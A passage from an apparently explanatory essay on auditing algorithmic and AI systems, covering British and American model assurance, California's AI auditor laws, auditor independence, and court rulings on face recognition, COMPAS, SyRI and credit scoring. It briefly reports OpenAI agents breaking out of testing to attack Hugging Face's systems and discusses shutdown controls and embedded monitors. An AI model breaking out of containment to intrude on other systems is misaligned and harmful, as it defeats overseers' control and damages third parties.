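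The Government Analysis Function asks for more separation between analyst and assurer as the analysis becomes more important and complex, with external audit at the top of the scale. A score that can delay 10,000 rent payments a year should be near the top, so the agency head would have good reason to refuse an assurer from the vendor.

### How much checking is enough

The amount of checking should match the risk, which depends on how likely an error is and how much damage it would do. The book lists reasons for more checking, such as a new method, a large effect on the public, or a decision that rests on the analysis alone. A fraud score that only prompts an investigator to open a file therefore needs less checking than one that stops a payment.

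Officials should not tolerate a high risk. They should first try to make errors less likely and, if they can't, consider abandoning the analysis. If the work has to go ahead anyway, the commissioner should fully understand the risk she is accepting.

The book also distinguishes verification, checking that the analysis meets its specification, from validation, checking that it suits its actual use. The vendor's model might meet a specification of 30 frauds in every 100 flags and still fail validation, because the agency wanted to use a flag as grounds for stopping somebody's rent money.

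Some of this advice is optional. "Shall" marks a requirement, "should" means that officials must comply or explain why they haven't, and "may" marks a good idea. The assurer must be independent (a "shall"), but most of the advice on black boxes is a "should" or weaker, and testing the model in live use is a "may".

### What the approver of a black box signs for

When nobody can follow a model's calculation, the Government Analysis Function puts more weight on the design of the work and on experts' checks of the outputs. Analysts would normally test the finished model on data they did not use to build it. They should consider automatic checks for odd behaviour, and decide in advance what would trigger retraining.

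The approver is then responsible for signing that "all risks and ethical considerations" around the black box have been addressed. The same book says that nobody will ever eliminate risk entirely, so "addressed" must allow for some remaining risk. An approver could sign honestly if she had a list showing each known risk, what staff had done about it, and who had accepted whatever risk remained. She could also ask an ethics committee to approve the model, and arrange for regular reports to the commissioner on the model's "health", meaning whether it still performs as expected.

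The recommended records would help her. A decisions log records each decision, its date, the reasons for it, and who made it and who signed it off, so it would show who chose a cut-off of 80 and why. An assurance statement describes the checks and the known limits. The analysis may also have a "sunset date", after which nobody should use it without a review. For the fraud score, a sensible date would be the day the vendor replaces the tested version.

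The public may see very little of this. Departments should publish a list of their business-critical models at least once a year, but they can leave a model out to protect commercial interests or because people might change their behaviour if they knew about it. Both reasons could apply to the fraud score.

The Department for Education's own checks missed an error in its calculation of school funding for 2024–25. The department reviewed the error in detail internally, then commissioned and published an independent review, which praised the team for taking responsibility. The four roles had not prevented the error, but a department that has kept records of its checks can at least find out which check failed.

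### How American banks should validate a model

American bank regulators replaced their guidance on models in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also called SR 26-2, supersedes a letter from 2011 called SR 11-7 and mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Two other federal regulators issued it jointly with the Federal Reserve. The guidance itself, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, divides validation into three parts:

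1. *Conceptual soundness.* Validators examine the design, the assumptions and the choice of data. Where a model's theory is hard to evaluate, they can use measures of interpretability or compare the model with others.
2. *Outcomes analysis.* They compare the model's outputs with what happened.
3. *Ongoing monitoring.* They check whether the model still works as customers, products and markets change.

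Suppose a model predicts that 2% of a bank's 10,000 borrowers will default within a year. The bank expects 200 defaults and gets 260. If borrowers defaulted independently of each other, the number would typically vary by about

√(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14

so an excess of 60 would almost never be due to chance. But borrowers often default together, for instance when a large employer closes, and the validators have to judge whether the model is wrong or the year was unusual. If errors persistently exceed the bank's thresholds, it may need to adjust or rebuild the model. The bank sets those thresholds itself.

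The regulators also recommend "effective challenge", which means criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing to get changes made. Standing matters because a junior validator may find a serious fault in a profitable model but be unable to stop its use.

Validation should normally come before first use. If an urgent need makes that impossible, the bank should tell the relevant people about the model's limits, and perhaps restrict its use or monitor the model more closely.

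A benefit agency could borrow most of this, but it would have to change the definition of risk. The regulators define "model risk" as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences. Under that definition, a model that turned away 1,000 reliable borrowers would count as a problem to the extent that it cost the bank money, though other laws protect the applicants.

### Vendor models, and models the guidance leaves out

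Banks also buy models they cannot inspect. The Federal Reserve accepts that a vendor may withhold its code, data or methods, but says the same principles apply. The bank should learn about the model's design, development data and performance, have its own staff or outsiders validate the model, and compare its outputs with outcomes for as long as the model is in use.

The regulators do not explain how a bank can judge the soundness of a design that the vendor won't describe. In practice the bank would have to either refuse to buy the model or rely heavily on outcomes analysis, which can take a year or more for loans and does not cover rejected applicants.

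The guidance is not binding, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of models leads to a breach of the law or to unsafe practices. In that case, an executive can't rely on having followed the guidance as a defence.

It also excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, because both are new and changing quickly. It therefore covers a neural network that predicts defaults but not a language model that summarises loan applications. The regulators refer banks to the banks' own risk management for the excluded tools. *Model Risk Management* (2026), an announcement by the OCC, which regulates national banks, adds that the three agencies plan to ask for information about how banks use AI, including generative and agentic AI.

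### Where the British and American guidance agree

| | British government | Large American banks |
|---|---|---|
| Force | Some parts mandatory, others "comply or explain" | Voluntary |
| Amount of checking | Depends on likely errors and their effects | Depends on the model's complexity, purpose and reach |
| Who checks | An assurer, who is never the analyst | Experts with enough independence and standing |
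| Limits | Analysts must describe them to users | Users should understand them |
| After launch | Regular review, with reports on the model's health | Monitoring and outcomes analysis |
| Who answers for it | One accountable person in each role, including the approver | Named people for each main task |

An agency head who followed either column would have better evidence to justify her signature than the vendor's test report. She would have a second opinion on the tests, a statement of what the model should not be used for, and a way to notice when the model got worse.

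In both countries, though, "independent" mainly means separate from the people who built the model. The assurer may work for the same department as the analyst, and a bank's validators are usually employed by the bank. The bank still has a reason to want careful validation, because it loses money if its validators approve a bad model. Their approval is much weaker evidence for outsiders, because the bank does not bear outsiders' losses.

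### A public audit office's findings

Public audit offices don't need the agencies they examine to give them work. In *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit tested nine algorithms against one set of basic requirements. These covered governance, the model and its data, privacy, and general IT controls such as who could access the system. The auditors also considered ethics. Six of the nine algorithms did not meet every requirement. The police, for example, had not checked for bias in a system that predicted where and when crimes would occur.

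These were system audits, so a pass meant that the agency had the main risks under control. It did not show how often the algorithm was right. An agency head could use the same requirements as a checklist before the auditors arrived, but would still need someone to test the outputs.

### Testing a model or testing a company's controls

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. An auditor can test their models or their controls, which are the procedures meant to keep the models safe.

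Suppose a developer promises not to release a model until testers have tried to make it break into computer networks and a safety committee has read the results. An auditor of controls would check that the tests took place and that the committee met before the release. An auditor of the model would try to make it break into networks. The developer could follow its procedure but use weak tests, and only the auditor of the model would be likely to notice. But finding today's model harmless is little evidence that next month's will be, and the developer's controls will still matter then.

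The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows the need to check both a model and its developer's controls. A test of the model could have revealed that OpenAI's agents were able to break into another company's systems, but someone would have had to examine OpenAI's controls to learn whether it had properly sealed off the computers it was testing them on.

Recent American measures mostly concern controls. In September 2026, President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The auditor's job therefore seems to be to examine the company more than its models, and a company could skip the promised audit without breaking the law.

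Illinois will require annual audits of frontier developers from 2028. At the federal level, Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts helped introduce a bipartisan bill in July 2026, according to MLex (2026). Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

### California's laws on auditors

California began by regulating AI auditors through two laws, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026. AB 1405 requires the auditors to register with the state, and SB 813 lets the state designate some of them as "independent verification organizations". An auditor seeking the designation must show that it can assess the risks of AI systems.

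These laws, however, cover audits of controls. The law in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) defines a covered audit as one that assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" needed for an AI system to comply with state law. It also states that no company has to have one.

CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes an earlier draft of the bill that went further, in which private bodies approved by the state would certify models. If a certified model injured someone, a court would presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person could show otherwise. This would have shifted the burden of proof, as an audit that presumes compliance does.

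A later draft would have created a state commission to write standards for auditors. According to a California State Assembly analysis, auditors would have used one set of standards to test whether a system met the law's minimum requirements, and another to test whether it went well beyond them. The legislature removed the commission and the standards on August 24. BSA, a software trade group, welcomed the change but still thought it premature for one state to set up its own scheme.

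Under the final law, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A law-firm article on Mondaq calls the exact meaning unclear and suggests courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. The wording refers to performing an audit and does not mention passing it. A court would presumably also want to read the findings, since a company that commissioned an audit and ignored the result would deserve very little credit.

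Each audit report under AB 1405 must describe the audit's scope, results and limitations, the remedies for any faults, and whether the company followed its internal safety standards. An earlier California law requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, but each developer writes its own, so a company could receive a good report for meeting undemanding standards.

Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom ordered officials to implement them sooner. They must publish the criteria for verification organisations by May 1, 2027, eight months early, and set up the register by December 1, 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. Unregistered auditors can keep working until January 1, 2029.

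### The expert group's proposals

Newsom also asked a group of experts how to strengthen the state's laws, and he released the resulting report on November 18, 2026. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises it. The main proposals would make up for what the legislature had removed in August, and more:

- The state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies.
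- Companies would have to undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and use.
- Companies would need a verified way to shut down their models, and the state could order a shutdown in an emergency.
- The state could limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI.

The second proposal would require testing the models, and the third would require checking at least one control. State standards would also prevent a company from passing an audit against easy rules it wrote itself.

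These are only recommendations. Legislators can introduce bills starting December 7. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and the power to order a shutdown, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

The proposals would do little for the benefit agency. The experts considered only catastrophic risks, which state law defines by thresholds such as a single event that kills more than 50 people. The proposals would not cover a fraud score that flagged too many honest seasonal workers. Some of the experts argue that once California has qualified auditors, it will be easier to evaluate models for other harms. The auditors' independence could plausibly help with that, but someone skilled at testing whether a model can attack a power grid may know very little about discrimination in housing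 benefit.

### When the audited company pays

Critics fear that AI companies will buy audits the way banks bought credit ratings before the financial crisis of 2008, and use them to reassure the public without changing anything, a practice known as audit-washing. Banks that sold bundles of mortgages paid credit rating agencies to rate them, and a bank that disliked one agency's opinion could go to another. The investors who relied on the ratings had no part in choosing the agency. The agencies gave their highest rating to many bundles that later failed.

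Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will want to work with them again. OpenAI gave METR free access to models for the Hugging Face inquiry, and The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) points out that the investigators used a model from the same family as one involved in the attack.

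A company can also benefit from choosing its auditor even when every auditor is honest. Like the vendor that requests 20 audits in the hope of one mistaken pass, it can hire one firm after another and not disclose the failures. If someone else assigns a single auditor, the company gets only one chance at a mistaken pass.

How serious the objection is depends on who relies on the audit. If the benefit agency pays a consultancy to test the vendor's model, the agency has a reason to want the truth, because a wrong answer will hurt it. If the vendor pays, the agency is in the same position as the investors. If the agency head later shows her own consultancy's report to a parliamentary committee, the committee is in that position, because by then she has a decision to defend.

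### Registration and rules on independence

California's remedy so far is to regulate auditors' conduct. According to Mondaq, a registered auditor may not take on an audit if a financial or other interest could reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, and it may not review its own earlier work. It also may not assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company in the previous 12 months. It must keep its reports for ten years. According to CalMatters' page on AB 1405, the state can remove auditors that break the rules from the register, and members of the public can report misconduct.

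Under SB 813, a verification organisation may accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a pass, but the organisation may still want to please the client so that it is hired again the next year. The listed rules also restrict auditors who used to work for the developer, but they do not cover auditors who would like to work there in the future.

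Registration makes gross misconduct riskier because an auditor could lose its livelihood. It does less to prevent leniency, which is hard to distinguish from an honest difference of judgement. The government would have to repeat some audits to detect leniency. New York City relied on complaints to enforce its hiring law, and it missed most of the problems that New York State's auditors found in the same published audits.

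### Taking the choice of auditor away from the company

The expert group suggested that California consider having state officials assign auditors to companies. This would keep companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and auditors would not need to please a company to be hired again.

Pollution auditing provides good evidence for this remedy. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo and co-authors, reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported far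 more truthfully, and the plants they audited then polluted less.

The researchers changed several things at once, so random assignment might achieve less without the rechecks. Rechecking is also easier for smoke than for AI, because a second inspector can measure the same chimney, while two competent auditors may disagree about whether a model is dangerous. Few organisations can audit a frontier model, so random assignment might often pick the auditor that the company would have chosen anyway.

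The experts have a more modest proposal on money, which is to add a surcharge to the fees AI companies pay auditors and spend it on CalCompute, a planned public computing service, according to CalMatters. Companies would still pay their auditors. If auditors could use CalCompute, they might depend less on free credits from the companies they examine, but it could not give them a frontier model to run. As long as audits are voluntary, the surcharge would also make companies slightly less likely to buy one.

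### Evaluators who work inside the company

Newsom's order also asked the experts to study placing independent monitors inside AI labs to conduct regular audits, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). These monitors could see a model before its release, watch how staff respond to a failed test, and notice missing records. A monitor who worked at OpenAI every day might have known where to find the transcripts that the Hugging Face investigators lacked on their first two visits.

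The same evaluator would depend on the company for her pass, her computer account and much of her information, and would eat lunch with the people she was assessing. If the company could end the arrangement at any time, she would be under more pressure than an auditor who visits once a year. A state that wanted embedded evaluators could choose and pay them itself, move them between companies every year or two, and let them publish their findings without the company's consent. It would also need to give them a legal right to stay, because the company is most likely to want them gone just after they have found a problem.

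## When do courts require reasons as well as tests?

An agency head who has paid for an independent audit of the fraud score may still have to defend the score in court. Judges have mostly dealt with two complaints about such systems. One is that the authority never checked the system for bias, which good tests can answer. The other is that people could not find out, or could not challenge, what the system had done in their own case, and test results have helped much less with that.

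### A police force that had not checked

The leading English case on the first complaint is the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020). South Wales Police scanned the faces of passers-by and compared them with a watchlist, using software from NEC. Ed Bridges, who had twice been near the cameras, argued that the force had breached the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination.

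Bridges did not claim that the software was biased. His expert witness, Anil Jain, said that face recognition can make more mistakes with groups that are poorly represented in its training data, but that he couldn't judge this software without knowing what it was trained on. The vendor said that the data contained roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities. It refused to reveal the data's exact make-up, scale and sources, which it called commercially sensitive.

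A lower court had rejected the complaint partly because it lacked firm evidence of bias. The Court of Appeal thought the lower court had this the wrong way round, since the duty exists so that authorities do not overlook information they ought to have. An authority must fulfil the duty before adopting a policy and while the policy lasts, must take reasonable steps to obtain information it lacks, and cannot delegate the duty. South Wales Police had never satisfied itself, "either directly or by way of independent verification", that the software had no unacceptable bias. NEC's secrecy might be understandable, but it did not excuse the police from the duty.

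The force pointed out that officers reviewed every match before anyone acted on it. The judges replied that people also misidentify strangers, and that these reviews gave the force no information about bias in the software.

The force also relied on a police constable's count of 290 alerts, of which 208 were false. White people accounted for 98.5% of the false alerts and 98% of the correct ones, so he saw no bias. But he did not know the race of the people who had walked past without causing an alert. About three of the false alerts concerned people who were not white. If 100,000 people had passed the cameras and 500 of them were not white, the false alert rate for those 500 would have been nearly three times the rate for white people. If 5,000 were not white, it would have been less than a third of the rate for white people. The force could not find out which case was closer to what happened,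 because it had a policy of protecting privacy by deleting the data of people who caused no alert.

The judgment did not require the force to explain the software or obtain the training data. Because the equality duty governs how an authority reaches a decision and not what it decides, a sound audit of the software's outputs before use could have done much to meet it. Bridges also won on other grounds. One was that officers had too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras, a problem that testing the software could not have fixed.

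### Tests with known faces

The Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police later had the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, test NEC's software. Tony Mansfield (2023) reported the results in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*. Testers who recruit their own subjects avoid the constable's problem because they know the sex and ethnicity of everyone the software scans.

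The software gives each pair of faces a similarity score and reports a match if it reaches a threshold. At a threshold of 0.6, it falsely matched about 1 in 6,000 people against a watchlist of 10,000. According to the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, a research centre in Cambridge, differences by race, age and gender were not statistically significant at that threshold or above. But Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reports a significant imbalance that disadvantaged Black people at 0.58 and 0.56. The favourable result therefore depends on the threshold as well as the software, so an official who relies on it needs a record of the threshold in use.

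The laboratory then tested a different product, made by Cognitec, which British police use to search the Police National Database. Officers submit a photograph from an investigation and receive a list of people who look similar. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the test. The testers photographed 401 people, recruited from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets, and searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs, divided equally between men and women of three ethnic groups. The database held another photograph of the same person in 3,513 searches but not in another 3,914, where any match was therefore false.

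With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But without a threshold, it also returns names when the right person is not in the database, and all of those names are wrong. The laboratory therefore also measured how often the software returned a false match at various thresholds.

| Threshold | Right person found | False match: white | False match: Asian | False match: Black | False match: Black women |
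|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At 0.80, the differences between white people and the other two groups, and between Black women and Black men (0.4%), were statistically significant. The exact ratios are much less certain, because the figure for white people is probably based on a single false match. At 0.90 there were no false matches, but the software found 98% of Asian people, 91% of white people and 87% of Black people, which matters if the police are trying to identify a victim.

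The National Physical Laboratory calls a system equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant. Under that definition, the software is equitable at a match threshold of 0.85, although Black women had a false match in 1.2% of searches and white people in none. The definition treats a system as equitable unless the test finds a significant difference, so a smaller test would be easier to pass. This test included only 60 Black women. Several photographs of one person also tend to fail together, which is probably why the standard error for Black women at 0.80 was 2.6 percentage points, about twice what independent searches would give.

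A false match mainly harms the person in the database whom the system wrongly names. The laboratory estimated the sex and ethnicity of these people if the photographs that police submitted had the same demographic mix as arrests. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would make up 9% of the top false matches, though they account for about 1% of the arrests in the calculation. White men would make up 29%, compared with 69% of arrests. The test did not cover whether officers would catch the mistakes, and most of its photographs were of good quality, which police photographs often are not.

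### What happened after the 2025 results

The police were already using the Cognitec software when the laboratory tested it. Under the principles in Bridges, a later test cannot make up for an earlier failure to check, but the duty continues, so the police had to respond to the result. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025), published on December 4, reports that police chiefs updated their equality assessments. According to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*, the Home Office had also bought a replacement with no statistically significant bias and asked the police inspectorate to review the use of face recognition.

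In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, complains that it had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office. The APCC, which represents elected police and crime commissioners, said police had used the technology "without adequate safeguards". An authority can therefore commission a careful audit and still be criticised for acting on it late or not sharing the results.

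### The ruling on London's cameras

The High Court considered the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition cameras in London in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (April 2026). The claimants were Shaun Thompson, a volunteer youth worker whom the cameras had misidentified, and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch. They argued that the force's policy gave officers too much freedom over where and against whom to use the cameras. The judges found that the policy, unlike the one in *Bridges*, set clear enough limits, and they dismissed the claim.

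The police relied on the laboratory's 2023 test to show that the software was accurate and treated groups alike. The claimants did not dispute the test or bring a claim under the equality duty, so the court never decided whether the test was enough to meet that duty. In *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (2026), the legal academic William Page calls this a missed opportunity and reports that Thompson intends to appeal.

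The court also heard how the cameras had performed on the street. From January to September 10, 2024, the system gave one false alert for every 33,435 faces. The police raised the threshold from 0.6 to 0.64 during July, and from September 11 to the end of the year none of the 453 alerts was false. There were 12 false alerts between January and October 10, 2025. This is much better than the test would suggest. The watchlists averaged about 15,500 people after the policy took effect, and if false matches increase in proportion to the length of the list, the test implies about one false match for every 3,800 faces at the old threshold. The higher threshold probably explains part of the improvement. But the police still delete the data of people who cause no alert, so they can't calculate the false alert rate for each ethnic group from street use.

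Thompson's case had little to do with these rates. The software had matched him to his brother, who was wanted for breaching bail after allegedly injuring Thompson. According to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026), officers threatened Thompson with arrest when he refused to give fingerprints. They let him go after checking police records about his brother, and a passport photograph on his phone confirmed who he was. Under the current policy, officers should not treat an alert alone as sufficient grounds for arrest, search or detention, so they need some further evidence about the person.

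### A sentence and a dismissal

American courts have considered how far a decision about one person can rest on a secret score. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin reviewed the sentence of Eric Loomis, who had pleaded guilty to two offences connected with a drive-by shooting. The sentencing judge had seen his COMPAS scores, which rated him at high risk of reoffending. The company that made COMPAS would not disclose how the tool weighed the information about him.

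Loomis argued that he could not check whether the score was accurate. The court replied that he could check what went into it, which was his answers to a questionnaire and his public criminal record. He also argued that the score described a group of people like him, when he was entitled to an individual sentence. The court accepted that this might have been a problem if the score had decided the sentence. But as Chesterman reports, it found that other factors independently supported the sentence and that the score was "not determinative". The court required future reports to include warnings for judges about the secrecy of COMPAS and the limits of its accuracy. One warning was that nobody had completed a validation study on Wisconsin's population.

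I find the first reply weak because Loomis could have corrected a wrong answer on the questionnaire but had no way to find an error in the calculation. The warnings don't solve this either, because a judge who learns that a score may be unreliable still doesn't know how much weight to give it.

Teachers in Houston had more success with a similar complaint. Their school district rated them with software from SAS, which estimated how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results. The district could dismiss teachers with low scores. SAS kept its formula and code secret even from the district, which admitted that it did not check the scores. The teachers' expert saw far more of the code than any teacher could, but still failed to reproduce the scores.

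In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court rejected the claim that the scores were too inaccurate to use, because the Constitution allows a government to use a blunt tool if it has some rational connection to the goal. However, the court let the teachers go to trial on whether the procedure was fair. A public employer that dismisses a teacher must give the teacher enough detail to show any mistake in the decision, and these teachers had no meaningful way to check for one. The court said SAS could keep its secrets, but if that secrecy made a fair procedure impossible, the remedy would be to end the district's policy. The district settled before trial and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

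Better test results would have helped the district against the first claim but not the second. If an audit had shown that 95% of scores were right, a teacher still could not have learned from it whether her own score was among the other 5%.

The two cases can be reconciled by looking at how much each decision depended on the score. The sentencing judge in Wisconsin had other reasons for the sentence, while a Houston teacher could lose a job largely because of the score. An agency head should therefore ask what reasons would support a decision without the score.

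### The Dutch fraud system

A Dutch case from February 2020 is closer to the example of the invented benefit agency. The government used a system called SyRI to combine records about work, tax, benefits and debts and to flag people who might be committing fraud. The government withheld the risk model and the indicators, arguing that people would change their behaviour if they knew them.

The District Court of The Hague held that the law behind SyRI breached the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights because it was not transparent or verifiable enough to justify the intrusion. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state could use new technology for it. But it could not check the government's description of the system, or establish that the system avoided discrimination when officials used it in poor neighbourhoods. The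 law also did not require officials to tell people that SyRI had flagged them.

A flag from SyRI did not stop anyone's benefit by itself, but the court still thought the flag significantly affected a person's private life. The agency head couldn't assume that a score was harmless just because an investigator made the final decision. Part of the court's objection was that nobody outside the government could examine the system. An independent audit might have met that part, but people still would not have known they had anything to challenge.

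### Meaningful information and trade secrets

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people. Those people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Strandburg cites a long scholarly dispute over what this phrase requires, and the EU Court of Justice has since settled part of that dispute.

In *SCHUFA* (2023), a bank refused a German applicant a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could not get an explanation from either company, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would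 not have to say. By the same reasoning, if investigators nearly always stop the payment when the fraud score flags a claim, a court might treat the flag as the decision.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to produce the result. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step in the calculation would be enough, because most people could not understand either.

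The company said that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. The court ruled that such a company must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot replace this case-by-case decision with a general exclusion for trade secrets. The vendor of a fraud score could therefore keep some information from claimants, but it could not decide alone what to withhold.

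### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, even if the decision was not fully automated. The right applies if an organisation based the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The list includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or withdraw essential benefits. Article 86 excludes systems for critical infrastructure and applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

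The organisation that uses the system must give the explanation, so a benefit agency could not refer the claimant to the vendor for it. The agency would have to describe what the score contributed to the decision and why the investigator stopped the payment. The text does not require the agency to provide the model's calculation.

It is unclear when Article 86 starts to apply. The original date was August 2, 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has since moved the duties on high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others. The earlier date covers listed uses such as benefits. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so it arguably applies already. But the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in the same chapter as the postponed duties, so people may be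 unable to rely on Article 86 before December 2027. An agency that uses such a system would be wise to prepare its explanations now.

### Duties to a class and duties to one person

These cases support a distinction between an authority's duties to groups and its duties to individuals. The equality duty in Bridges concerns a system's effect on groups. The natural evidence for that effect is rates by group, which an authority can obtain without seeing inside the model. The duty to a dismissed teacher or a refused borrower concerns the facts of that person's case. Chesterman makes a similar point about legal decisions, which courts reach by assessing the individual case rather than by predicting the most likely outcome from many others.

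In the benefit example, a claimant could accept that the audit of the score was faultless and still be one of the 7,000 people the score wrongly flags each year.

Explaining individual decisions does not fulfill the duty to the class, either. An agency could give 1,000 people accurate reasons for refusing them and never notice that it refuses one nationality twice as often as others. Strandburg cites Talia Gillis and Josh Simons, who think institutions should justify their use of machine learning to regulators and other oversight bodies instead of to individuals. That makes sense for design choices, which a single claimant can rarely judge. But a regulator that approved the design would not know whether an investigator had misread one claimant's payslips.

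None of these courts ordered anyone to publish a model. The Houston court would have made the district stop relying on the scores, and the EU court thought that a formula alone would not help. This leaves the agency head a fairly easy way to meet her duty to individuals. If an investigator stops a payment because bank statements show undeclared wages, the statements are the reason and the claimant can respond to them. The score explains only why someone looked at the file, though the agency should still tell the claimant that it used one. This approach works only if investigators look for evidence and continue the payment when they find none.

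### "With this income you would have been approved"

A vendor may reply that it can give reasons without opening the model, for example by telling a borrower that the bank would have approved the loan if her income had been £3,000 higher. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed such counterfactual statements in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2018) to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better result next time. The EU court gave this approach some support in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, suggesting that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result.

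This is often a good answer for credit decisions. A borrower who learns that her income was £3,000 too low can check whether the bank recorded it correctly and knows roughly what to change. Anyone who can query the model can produce the statement, so the vendor can keep the model's weights secret.

But there are usually many true counterfactuals. A fraud score of 83 might fall below 80 if the claimant had moved house one less time, had a steadier income, or lived in another district. An agency that mentions only the house moves is telling the truth but hiding that her district counted against her. It could reduce this problem by reporting, for each important input, the smallest change that would bring the score below 80, including inputs it would prefer not to discuss. The advice may also be out of date within three months, when the vendor replaces the model.

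A counterfactual also doesn't explain why the fact it cites should matter. Lenders and borrowers both understand why income is relevant to a loan. But "We would not have suspected you if you had moved less often" is hardly a reason to believe that the claimant committed fraud, even if it describes the model accurately. Counterfactuals can explain a refusal under a criterion that is already acceptable, but they cannot justify the criterion. In fraud detection, they also show dishonest claimants what to change.

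### Black-box audits as evidence

Claimants who suspect a system may have to rely on an outside audit. *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law* (Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan, 2022) examines what such an audit is worth in court, mainly under French law. It divides audits into two forms, named after a policeman on patrol and a detective.

A "Bobby" audit checks an exact rule. If a travel site claims to list flights from cheapest to most expensive, an auditor can prove the claim false by finding one flight listed above a cheaper one. Similarly, a matched pair of claims could prove that the fraud score uses nationality. Le Merrer and colleagues think this form of audit suits prosecution best, but it works only for exact rules, such as "show no adverts to children under nine", and not for vague ones, such as "show them no shocking videos".

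A Bobby audit that finds no violation proves much less. Le Merrer and colleagues write that if *N* queries reveal no violation, the chance of a violation is typically below 1/*N*. That bound is too low, since the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 3/*N*.

A "Sherlock" audit investigates without a fixed rule. The auditor invents inputs, collects the outputs and trains a copy of the system, called a surrogate, to study. This might show that a travel site favours one airline. But the analysis describes the copy, and Le Merrer and colleagues expect that a court will give the analysis little weight if it admits it. They consider it more useful to whistleblowers.

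The stronger form of evidence can be harder to get admitted. Bobby audits often use real people's data, and a judge may exclude the results if the auditor had no right to use that data, for instance because she collected CVs from the web without consent. Both kinds of audit also need permission from the law or from the system's owner, and an auditor without permission risks prosecution whatever she finds. The agency head can avoid much of this risk by putting a right to audit in the vendor's contract and having the auditor use the agency's own files, under data protection rules.

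An audit must also address the legal question before the court. In the London case, the claimants submitted modelling by Martin Utley, a professor of operational research, who estimated that the policy would allow cameras in 85% of the police district. He later revised this to 62% by counting only roads and paths. The police calculated that the crime hotspots where they could actually use cameras covered 7.6% of London. The High Court refused to admit Utley's reports because the share of a city that a policy covers does not determine whether it is lawful. It also disregarded much of Carlo's evidence because, although she had watched many deployments, she wrote as a campaigner rather than an impartial expert.
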